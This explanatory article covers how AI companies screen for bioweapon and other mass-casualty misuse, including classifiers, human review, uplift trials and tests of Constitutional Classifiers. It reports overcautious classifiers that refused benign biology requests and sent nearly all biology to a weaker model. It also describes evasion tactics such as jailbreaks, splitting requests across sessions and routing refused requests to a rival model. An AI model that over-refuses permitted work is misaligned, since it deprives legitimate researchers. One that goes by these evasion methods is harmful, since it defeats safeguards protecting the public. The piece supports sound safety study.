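# AI misuse for mass-casualty attacks: attempts, safety classifiers, threat sharing and reports to police

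## How AI companies screen for mass-casualty misuse

Mass-casualty misuse of AI means using an AI model to prepare an attack that could kill or injure many people. Developers worry most about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but the term also covers high-yield explosives and attacks on computer systems that people's lives depend on. Companies that run large chatbots, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), try to prevent this misuse with a series of safeguards, starting with the model's refusal to help and ending, in rare cases, with a report to the police.

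Companies decide what to block by subject and by kind of help, because no screening system can estimate a death toll from a chat. A student may ask how anthrax causes disease, but a request for working help with producing it is an elicitation attempt, an effort to get harmful help that the developer wants the model to withhold. Some users begin by probing, or sending repeated requests to learn what the safety system blocks. Others use a jailbreak, an input that makes the model give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on most or all harmful questions in a field. Developers fear it more than any single harmful answer because whoever has one can reuse it for each new problem.

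The people who try to misuse AI are a mixed group. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, OpenAI plans for lone individuals, non-state groups, state programmes and insiders. The mix in the cases that companies have published is slightly different. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, and the actors include suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals and politically motivated individuals. The criminals mostly stole data or ran frauds. The biology cases involved working scientists, some of them on state-backed projects, and Anthropic does not assert that they meant harm.

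### Uplift, for novices and for experts

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other tools they already have. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) measures it against the sorts of tools that attackers had in 2023. By that measure, an alarming answer that repeats a textbook gives almost no uplift, while a dull-looking answer that shows how to fix a failed experiment may give a lot.

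OpenAI defines two levels of biological risk by whom a model could help. A model reaches "High" if it could meaningfully assist a novice in creating a known threat, and "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new one or do the whole job without a human. OpenAI expects novices to struggle with lab work, both with hands-on skills that papers seldom record and with working out why a procedure failed. Experts already have those skills and are more likely to be held back by a lack of ideas or by the difficulty of designing a new pathogen. The company treats GPT-6 Astra as High but not Critical. The model scored 56% on 322 virology troubleshooting questions, compared with 31% for a human expert at about the 80th percentile, but it fell short of the expert level on a test about errors in published lab protocols. It crossed none of the four thresholds that OpenAI now uses to look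 for Critical ability.

Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, which gives a monitoring system many chances to detect the misuse. An expert might need only a few answers, each of which could pass for ordinary research. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker when a little guidance is enough, and it judges such threats less likely, with some uncertainty.

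OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card of July 2025 describes a more direct test of uplift than exam scores. OpenAI had contractors with science backgrounds outside biology take two one-hour quizzes on producing dangerous biological agents. They used search engines for both quizzes, and for one they also had ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse and act on the web. On abrin, a plant toxin, the average score was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. On anthrax, it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with. OpenAI had sized the trial to detect a large effect, a gap of 0.6 standard deviations, and found none, but the trial could have missed a modest one. Participants also used the product with safeguards in place, so the trial measured only the help those safeguards allowed, rather than everything the underlying model could have taught.

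### One message through the layers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with growing a dangerous virus and wraps the request in a jailbreak.

The first safeguard is the model itself, which developers train to refuse explicit requests for weapons help and to answer borderline ones in general terms. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the default for the public as supporting expert understanding while withholding the detail a novice would need. Refusal can fail because it depends on the same model the attacker is trying to manipulate. On a fixed set of high-risk biology jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 97.3%. Attacker models had written those prompts to beat the older generation, so the lower figure doesn't measure refusals in ordinary traffic. It does show why OpenAI has other safeguards for when refusal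 fails.

If the model starts to comply, a separate program called a safety classifier reads the conversation or the model's internal signals and flags or blocks dangerous content. It can check replies as well as requests, so it can catch a harmful reply to a harmless-sounding request. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, hoping that a trick that fools one won't fool the other. In some higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, a classifier monitors patterns in the model's internal activity and pauses the reply while a second check determines whether the content is harmful.

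OpenAI screens all conversations in two tiers. A fast classifier checks whether the subject is sensitive, and if it is, a slower reasoning model sorts the content into a category. The ChatGPT agent card names three categories for biology: weaponization, which has almost no legitimate use; high-risk dual-use work, meaning help that would let someone design, modify, grow or deploy a self-replicating agent; and low-risk general explanation. In the tests the card reports, the fast classifier caught 96% of biology conversations, and 74% of what it flagged was biology. The reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard test set, and 65% of its flags were right. The other 35% were false positives, meaning harmless content flagged as dangerous. OpenAI chose to accept more false positives in return for fewer misses. Anthropic's equivalent, Constitutional Classifiers, has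 gone through much longer public testing.

Both tiers work while the user waits. Offline classifiers check stored conversations, and Anthropic notes that they can outperform real-time ones because they are free of the limits on delay and computing power. They can also check more than one conversation together. In the weapons-software cases that Anthropic published in 2026, the users split their work over many sessions so that only someone who had the whole series could work out the aim.

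This layer has gaps. Under zero data retention, an arrangement some business customers have, the provider does not keep the content of conversations. Real-time checks can still run, but the provider has little to study afterwards. Resellers also make it harder to tell who is using a model. Anthropic found a relay behind one Claude account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. None of these layers covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's monitoring.

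Escalation means passing a flagged conversation to a stronger classifier, then to human reviewers, then possibly to the authorities. Companies also receive tips from outside, and OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* page lists user reports alongside its automated tools. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at behaviour over time, because automated systems may pick up a signal without capturing intent. A reviewer can recognise that a user is a novelist or a frightened person reading the news. Reviewers with expertise in biological threats help assess conversations about biology. OpenAI once tested this pipeline on two days of traffic from attackers it had hired. All the active attackers landed in the high-risk queue, and staff banned them. The test is stronger evidence that the pipeline catches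 people who attack all day than that it would catch someone who asks one careful question a week.

A ban is the usual penalty, although OpenAI may first move an account to a stricter version of the model or ask the user to apply for verified access. Investigations around a ban examine sign-up details, network routes and linked accounts as well as the user's text. Bans do not always keep users out. After one set of bans in May 2026, Anthropic found that the operator had returned within days.

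The same operator had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Neither company could have traced this from its own logs alone, which is the argument for sharing findings between companies. Anthropic notified the affected laboratories and government authorities.

The last step is a law enforcement referral, in which a company chooses to tell police about a user without a court order. Police can find out things a chat log doesn't show, such as whether the person has bought anything or made threats elsewhere. OpenAI refers users to police when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk to others, a threshold that drew heavy criticism after the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. The company made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI gave no breakdown,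 so the public cannot tell how many, if any, concerned mass-casualty weapons.

### Why most flags are false

In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), an OpenAI representative set the standard at "near perfection", with human monitoring to quickly catch what automation misses. An example with invented numbers shows how hard that standard is to meet.

In a hypothetical case, users hold 1 billion conversations with a chatbot, and 100 of these are real attempts to get help with a mass-casualty weapon. A classifier that catches 95% of the attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations would produce 95 true flags and about 1,000,000 false ones. If a second stage keeps 90% of the true flags and 0.1% of the false ones, about 86 true flags and 1,000 false ones remain.

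| Invented example | Real attempts | Harmless conversations | Real attempts as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,999,900 | 1 in 10 million |
| After the first classifier | 95 | about 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10,500 |
| After the second stage | about 86 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 13 |

The calculation is Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of real attempts flagged ÷ share of harmless conversations flagged)

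The first stage multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.001, or 950, and the second by 0.90 ÷ 0.001, or 900. Together they raise the odds 855,000-fold. The odds began at 1 to 10 million, so they rise only to about 1 to 12.

Escalation reduces the number of conversations that people must review. If a reviewer needs five minutes per conversation, reading the first classifier's flags would take more than 80,000 hours, about a year's work for forty people. The second stage cuts that to roughly 90 hours. Using the second stage alone on all billion conversations would take far more computing and still leave a million false flags. Even after both stages, twelve of every thirteen conversations that reviewers see come from innocent people, and about 14 of the 100 real attempts never reach a reviewer.

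The example is also optimistic because it assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If the first stage wrongly flags a virologist's question, the second is likely to do the same. If the second stage kept 10% of the false flags, reviewers would have to read 100,000 harmless conversations, and only about one in every 1,200 conversations they read would be a real attempt.

An attacker is more likely to be detected the more conversations they have. If each conversation has an 86% chance of reaching a reviewer, and the chances are independent, then the chance that at least one of three conversations reaches a reviewer is above 99%. This is why both companies put weight on the assumption that a novice needs weeks of help. A universal jailbreak removes this advantage, because an input that gets past the classifiers once will probably do so every time.

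Counting real attempts is even harder. If the number of attempts in the example fell by half to 50, the reviewers' queue would shrink from about 1,086 conversations to about 1,043. A rise in the first classifier's false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.104% would almost hide that change. With no attackers, the queue would still hold 1,000 conversations. Random checks would not solve the problem, because staff would have to read some 10 million conversations to expect to find one attempt.

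Published test scores need the same caution. The 65% for ChatGPT agent's slower monitor came from a test set that OpenAI had packed with jailbreaks and borderline cases. Where such cases are rare, a much smaller share of the flags will be correct. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives a real count to compare with the invented one. It reports that hundreds of users had asked how to build biological weapons and make poisons since summer 2025. Some got step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow, and OpenAI suspended the accounts. The figure covers only the requests that came to light, and it doesn't show which users were dangerous and which were only curious.

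### Why the text does not settle intent

In biology and computer security, human review often cannot resolve the remaining doubt, because what people type does not show their purpose. Dual-use research can serve medicine or defence but can also serve a weapon, and the two kinds of user may ask for exactly the same thing. OpenAI's high-risk category explicitly includes work towards vaccines and treatments. The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) says a basic reason misuse is possible is that generative AI cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones.

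An open statement of bad intent is easy to catch, and Anthropic argues that it often marks an unsophisticated actor. Capable actors keep their requests plausible, and may even believe the reasons they give. The Soviet programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, a senior official there who defected in 1992, said some colleagues learned the real purpose only after they were promoted to an inner circle. If one of them had asked a chatbot a question before then and honestly explained what it was for, the explanation would have been wrong.

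Security work has the same difficulty, because defenders may have to show that a flaw can be exploited to know whether it is serious, and attackers do the same work. OpenAI adds that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions and accounts into something harmful.

Stricter filters block more dangerous requests, but they also block more benign ones. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on, the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%. OpenAI executives reportedly told staff that models should not refuse too often, for fear of blocking health researchers.

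Trusted access programmes give verified users capabilities withheld from the public, checking the person or institution instead of the wording of a request. In OpenAI's tests on tasks that required a working demonstration of a software flaw, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% under its normal safeguards and 92% under the settings for verified defenders. Anthropic has concluded that such programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities. But they depend on their vetting, and a thief can take over a trusted account. Most of the scientists at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, would also have passed a check of employment records.

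## Claude Opus 4 and the first launch with bioweapons safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers that screened for biological weapons work. It was the company's first launch under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Earlier models ran under ASL-2, a baseline that includes training a model to refuse weapons requests.

The levels are part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets a model's protections according to what the model can do. A model reaches the ASL-3 threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a CBRN weapon and use it. Anthropic must also apply ASL-3 to any model that it cannot yet show is well below that threshold, which is why it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4. At launch, Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections,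 and it said it might remove them if the model proved to be below the threshold.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the timing. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic also wanted practice with the safeguards, because it expected the first version to have faults and preferred to find them before it had a model that certainly needed the protection.

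Part of ASL-3 is meant to prevent theft of the model, because a stolen copy would run without any classifier. Anthropic protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with more than 100 security controls designed mainly to stop sophisticated attackers outside governments.

At first the classifiers blocked only biological weapons content, not the full range of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Anthropic said in the Opus 4 system card that it did not run its own chemical weapons tests and relied on analysis by the British and American AI safety institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested the company's models for nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic does not publish the results. Outsiders can therefore examine the case for the launch only on biology.

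### What "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" means

ASL-3 requires safeguards that make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's dangerous capabilities. Anthropic argued in its safeguards report that it could not responsibly put a number on this standard because nobody has solid real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons. It interpreted the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely ways a model could help someone build and use a CBRN weapon, and to put significant obstacles in the way. It rejected stricter readings, which would have required it to guard against every path or stop every attempt, as disproportionate.

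Anthropic wrote the standard, chose how to interpret it and judged that it had passed. It published its reasoning with redactions, so outsiders can check the logic but not the details of the threats it considered.

Anthropic assumed that a novice would need help for weeks or months, and therefore a universal jailbreak that leaves the answers detailed and correct. In 2025 anyone could find such jailbreaks online for most models without classifiers. Anthropic therefore aimed to make them rare and short-lived, and predicted that a highly effective, publicly known one would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The company thought it could often fix a newly found weakness within ten days. Its evidence that such jailbreaks are hard to find comes from attacks on its Constitutional Classifiers.

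An attacker could also discover a jailbreak privately or buy one, exploit a trusted customer's exemption, steal the model, or piece an answer together from harmless-looking questions. Anthropic judged each of these unlikely. Buying a jailbreak on the black market, for instance, would require one that paid bug hunters had not found, a seller who kept it from them, and a buyer willing to risk detection.

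Open access on one day in every five to ten amounts to four to eight days over a six-week project. That would badly hamper an attacker who gets stuck every day and needs an answer before going on, but it would hamper one who could save up questions for an open day and work alone in between much less. Anthropic concedes that a novice might get a useful plan quickly and then carry it out without the model, but it provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis.

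### The trials behind the decision

Anthropic's most direct evidence on uplift came from a planning exercise. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

The internet group averaged 25%. The group with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic assessed alongside Opus 4, averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Opus 4's uplift was therefore 2.53 times. Anthropic had decided beforehand that anything up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the 2.8 threshold, but Anthropic thought the result was too close to it to rule out the need for ASL-3.

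The caution was sensible because the groups were so small. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have been an uplift of about 2.9 times, which is above the lower line. The trial could raise concern about a model, but it could hardly have shown that one was very dangerous, because even a perfect score of 100% is only four times 25%, which is below the upper line.

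Every participant's plan had critical failures. Participants only wrote plans, without doing lab work or buying anything, and Anthropic called such trials much weaker stand-ins for a real attack. The trials may also understate what a patient attacker could do, because a real attacker would have far longer than two days to find and fix mistakes.

Other tests of Opus 4 had mixed results. It scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long virology design tasks, where a score below 0.50 would have helped to rule out ASL-3 and a score above 0.80 would have counted towards it. It beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and below Anthropic's threshold of 27, though Anthropic had little trust in the grading. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model for three days and reported substantially higher risk in parts of the process, along with errors by the model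 that would have stopped many attackers.

A further trial tested how much uplift remains when a jailbreak gets past the safeguards. Anthropic divided 24 people with science backgrounds but no biology experience into three equal groups and gave them up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. The group with an unprotected model did significantly better than the group with only the internet. The third group had a protected model and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. It did no better than the internet group, even with an extra day to make up for technical problems. The jailbreak got past the safeguards but seems to have made the model's answers worse. This supports Anthropic's focus on jailbreaks that preserve the quality of answers, but the trial tested only one jailbreak with eight people, and the company warned against generalizing from the result.

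### OpenAI's "High" designation

OpenAI took a similar step two months after Anthropic. In June 2025 it had warned that its coming models were likely to reach "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices. In July it launched ChatGPT agent and treated it as High as a precaution, acknowledging in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

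Under its own rules, OpenAI cannot release a model rated High to the public without safeguards it considers sufficient. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI supplemented its usual refusals, screening and review with rewards for people who report jailbreaks.

The two companies had reached nearly the same threshold and the same precaution. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on some of the same outside expertise. Both have used SecureBio to test their models, and the leading developers share a SecureBio virology exam through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If exams and written plans overstate what a novice can do in a laboratory, both companies would have made the same mistake.

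### Novices in a real laboratory

There was good reason to suspect that AI models did better on exams than at helping people with laboratory work. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But hands-on studies of novices were rare, and the few that existed were short or had ten participants or fewer.

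*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a far larger trial. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they used a harmless virus to work through five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to choose, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

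Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, or 5.2%. Of the 76 without it, five did, or 6.6%.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

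The partial results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and more of them completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded in keeping cells alive, compared with 55% of those without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

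Records of participants' actions help explain why strong exam scores did not carry over. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for routine procedures, but when the task was assembling DNA, they often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, errors that a novice would have trouble noticing. People who used the models more did no better at keeping cells alive. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see AI as less useful, while the internet group grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

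*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did much better than novices with only the internet on biosecurity-related tasks done on a computer, and even outperformed experts. A real attacker would have to do laboratory work as well, so this large gain in knowledge matters only to the extent that the attacker is limited by a lack of knowledge.

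### Are skill and materials still the barrier?

Sceptics argue that a weapon requires trained people, equipment and materials that are hard to get, and that a chatbot supplies none of them. The laboratory trial fits this view well, and its conditions were easier than those a real attacker would face. The organisers provided a laboratory with all the equipment and materials the tasks required, simplified some of the work, and let participants do the tasks separately rather than as one project. A real attacker would have to find the laboratory, the money and the materials, and avoid attracting attention.

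In other respects the trial restricted the novices. They worked four hours a day, could not study at home and had no human help, while a determined person could keep going for a year. The trial used models from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. Hong and colleagues caution against reading their result as a worst case.

In the same trial, more than half of the internet-only group managed to keep cells alive. Biologists usually learn this from a mentor, and the researchers had expected novices to find it difficult. Hands-on skill may be easier to pick up than many experts assume, at least for some tasks. Anthropic had already reported in 2025 that some of the experts it surveyed thought the importance of such skill was overstated. The result doesn't show that AI is dangerous, since this group learned without it, but it gives sceptics less reason to rely on lack of skill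 as a barrier.

The sceptics have the stronger argument about novices in 2025. The best evidence shows that AI helped them modestly at most, and that few succeeded with or without it. The sceptics' case is much weaker for someone who already has a laboratory and years of training, and who lacks only expertise that a model might supply.

### Claude Fable 5 and the expert threshold

By 2026 Anthropic had split its threshold for chemical and biological weapons in two. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons. It has CB-2 capabilities if it could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic first hesitated seriously over whether a model had CB-2 capabilities with Claude Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026.

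The strongest evidence came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a fictional plant disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days to produce without AI. All six teams had the model, so the exercise could not measure how much it helped them. The results suggest that specialist knowledge was no longer an advantage, but with only three teams of each kind, different participants might have changed the ranking.

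Anthropic also ran two trials on weapons scenarios. In the chemistry trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three used only the internet. The model gave moderate help overall, but the plans made with it, though they seemed plausible, had problems of physics and scale that it could not solve. In the biology trial, five three-person teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages. They reported the least help with acquiring and producing an agent, as the sceptics would expect. All five plans had critical gaps. The chemistry control group of three was too small to be useful, and the biology results relied partly on the teams' ratings of their own experience.

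Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it went along with flawed plans even when it had spotted the flaws. But Anthropic thought it could already speed up expert teams and might replace world-class specialists in a few areas. The company judged the catastrophic risk from new weapons to be low, but higher than for any previous model. It added that a highly capable state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model, for instance by stealing it.

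The public version, Claude Fable 5, uses the same underlying model with broader restrictions. A classifier detects biology requests and redirects them to a weaker model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The classifier covered nearly all of biology, including questions from patients and students, whereas the ASL-3 classifiers on Opus 4 had targeted a narrow range of weapons content. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately blocked almost all biology at launch because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

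Passing a question to a weaker model makes a false positive less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer. On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology handovers in its tests, mostly because it let through everyday health and classroom questions. That figure does not measure how many dangerous requests now get through, although Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for much of their work. By then the blocked requests went to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic also treats as CB-1, so the fallback model needs protection against misuse by novices too.

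In September 2026 Anthropic linked these limits to an assurance it could no longer give. Tests of its 2025 models, including Opus 4, had clearly shown that the models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For its current models, the company wrote, "we cannot make that same assurance". The earlier assurance covered only sophisticated users. Anthropic never gave one about novices for Opus 4, and it applied ASL-3 because it was unsure on that point. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* omits this distinction, which makes the change sound like a reversal of the 2025 decision.

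Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence, told Volz that only trusted researchers should have access to AI capable of this level of biology. Anthropic moved in that direction when it launched Fable 5.1, announcing an access programme for advanced biology developed with the US government. It said it expected to open enrolment for scientists soon.

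In the September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reaches the same verdict as in June, judging that the model has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra High but not Critical, a roughly equivalent rating. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision, noted that the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May 2026, two major model releases earlier. Such tests also cannot check the most important point, whether the biological designs Anthropic's models produce would work, and Anthropic has no other way to find out before launch.

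## Constitutional Classifiers and the tests of their robustness

Claude Opus 4 and Claude Fable 5 are guarded by a family of classifiers that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic published the original design in February 2025 and a reworked version in January 2026. Paid testers and volunteers have spent thousands of hours attacking both versions, and their attempts provide much of the public evidence on how hard it is to get weapons information out of a guarded model.

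### From written rules to a trained classifier

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about which kinds of content the model may produce. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas.

To train the classifiers, Anthropic has Claude write many requests and replies for each kind of content the rules allow or forbid. Anthropic then translates some of these into other languages and rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise a forbidden subject even when it is disguised. It also adds a fixed set of harmless questions from a contractor to reduce false alarms.

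The first version used this material to train two classifiers. One read the user's message, and the other read the model's reply as it was generated and could stop it partway. When someone discovers an attack that the rules do not cover, staff can amend the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

Anthropic tested this version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective attacks then known. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. These rates are for jailbreak prompts, so neither is the chance that an ordinary harmful request gets an answer. A determined attacker would also change a failed prompt and try again, which a fixed set of prompts doesn't test. If each try had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker would need about 23 tries on average to get one answer.

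The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised the share of conversations in which Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals in Anthropic's sample of 5,000 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. At that rate, there would be 38,000 extra refusals in ten million conversations.

### The first bounty and the public challenge

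A bug bounty pays outsiders to find and report weaknesses. Anthropic ran one on an early prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run for Anthropic to offer it to customers in that form.

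In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version that was cheaper to run and less restrictive to the public for a week. It challenged people to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 13,960 people who tried, 339 got past the first question, and together those 339 spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four people got through all eight questions, all of them in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case, and it paid the four $55,000 in total.

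Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, by Anthropic's estimate, and the average was 50. Even those who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth, so a "universal" jailbreak still took work to apply to a new question.

The contest was easier in some ways than a real attack would be. Participants learned from an automatic grader when an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone building a weapon would have to find that out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them. However, the classifiers it later deployed were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, and the company warned that they might be less robust than the ones in the contest.

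### The January 2026 version

The first version classified the request and the reply separately, although a reply may make sense only in light of the request. Further testing found attacks that got past both classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's replacement, built in three steps.

The first new design was an exchange classifier, which checks the request and then reads the reply a batch of words at a time, along with everything before it. Testers found about half as many serious weaknesses in it per attempt as in the older pair of classifiers, but it cost 50% more to run.

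To reduce the cost, they put a smaller classifier in front. It reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the stronger classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one leads to a second check, not a refusal. This cut the cost by a factor of 5.4, though a good part of the saving came from newer models and faster software. The small classifier accounted for 77% of the remaining cost because it had to read every exchange.

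The last step replaced that small classifier with a linear probe, which needs almost no extra computation. While a language model writes, it computes many internal numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) and normally discards them. The probe multiplies each number by a weight fixed in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. For one mid-sized model, the researchers estimate that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

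The probe's training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, so standard training would penalise the probe for scoring the opening as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the points where the probe's score was highest. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger it.

In the finished system the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, where a separate classifier reads the exchange and the system combines the two scores:

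final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone because the two parts tend to make different mistakes. Two separate classifiers gave more similar results, so adding a second one helped less.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the finished system with the earlier designs, including their own rebuilt version of the original pair. They count an attack as a "high-risk" weakness if it gets acceptable answers to at least six of eight weapons questions, and the table lists it as universal if it gets acceptable answers to all eight. An answer is acceptable if it contains at least half as many of the key details as an unguarded model's answer.

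| Design | Computing cost (original pair = 100) | High-risk weaknesses found | Of these, universal | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Finished system, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

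The widely quoted fortyfold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four designs. Relative to the original pair, the reduction is about 29-fold. For a company deciding whether to run the system, the important figure is its compute relative to the model it guards, which Anthropic puts at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7%.

The refusal figure comes from a shadow test, in which the system scored a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025 alongside the safeguards already in use. It would have refused one query in 2,000 (0.05%). Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38% it reported for the first version, but the drop is only about a third compared with the rebuilt original pair, and the two intermediate designs refused slightly less. Adding the probe therefore greatly reduced the computation the system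 needed but slightly increased refusals.

### What "none found" proves

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the finished system without finding a universal jailbreak, but that result depends partly on how the term is defined. The one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to find, worked on six or seven of the eight questions. Elsewhere, the same paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions, and this attack meets that definition.

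Luck could also explain some of the improvement. Testers found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the original pair. If the new system were as easy to break, 198,000 attempts would yield about one on average, and none roughly a third of the time. The count of high-risk weaknesses is somewhat better evidence, since at the old rate testers should have found three or four and they found one. These estimates treat attempts as independent, but attackers build on what they have already tried. The questions, the rewards and the guarded models also changed between tests. The new system is probably harder to break than the original, but the data do not show by how much.

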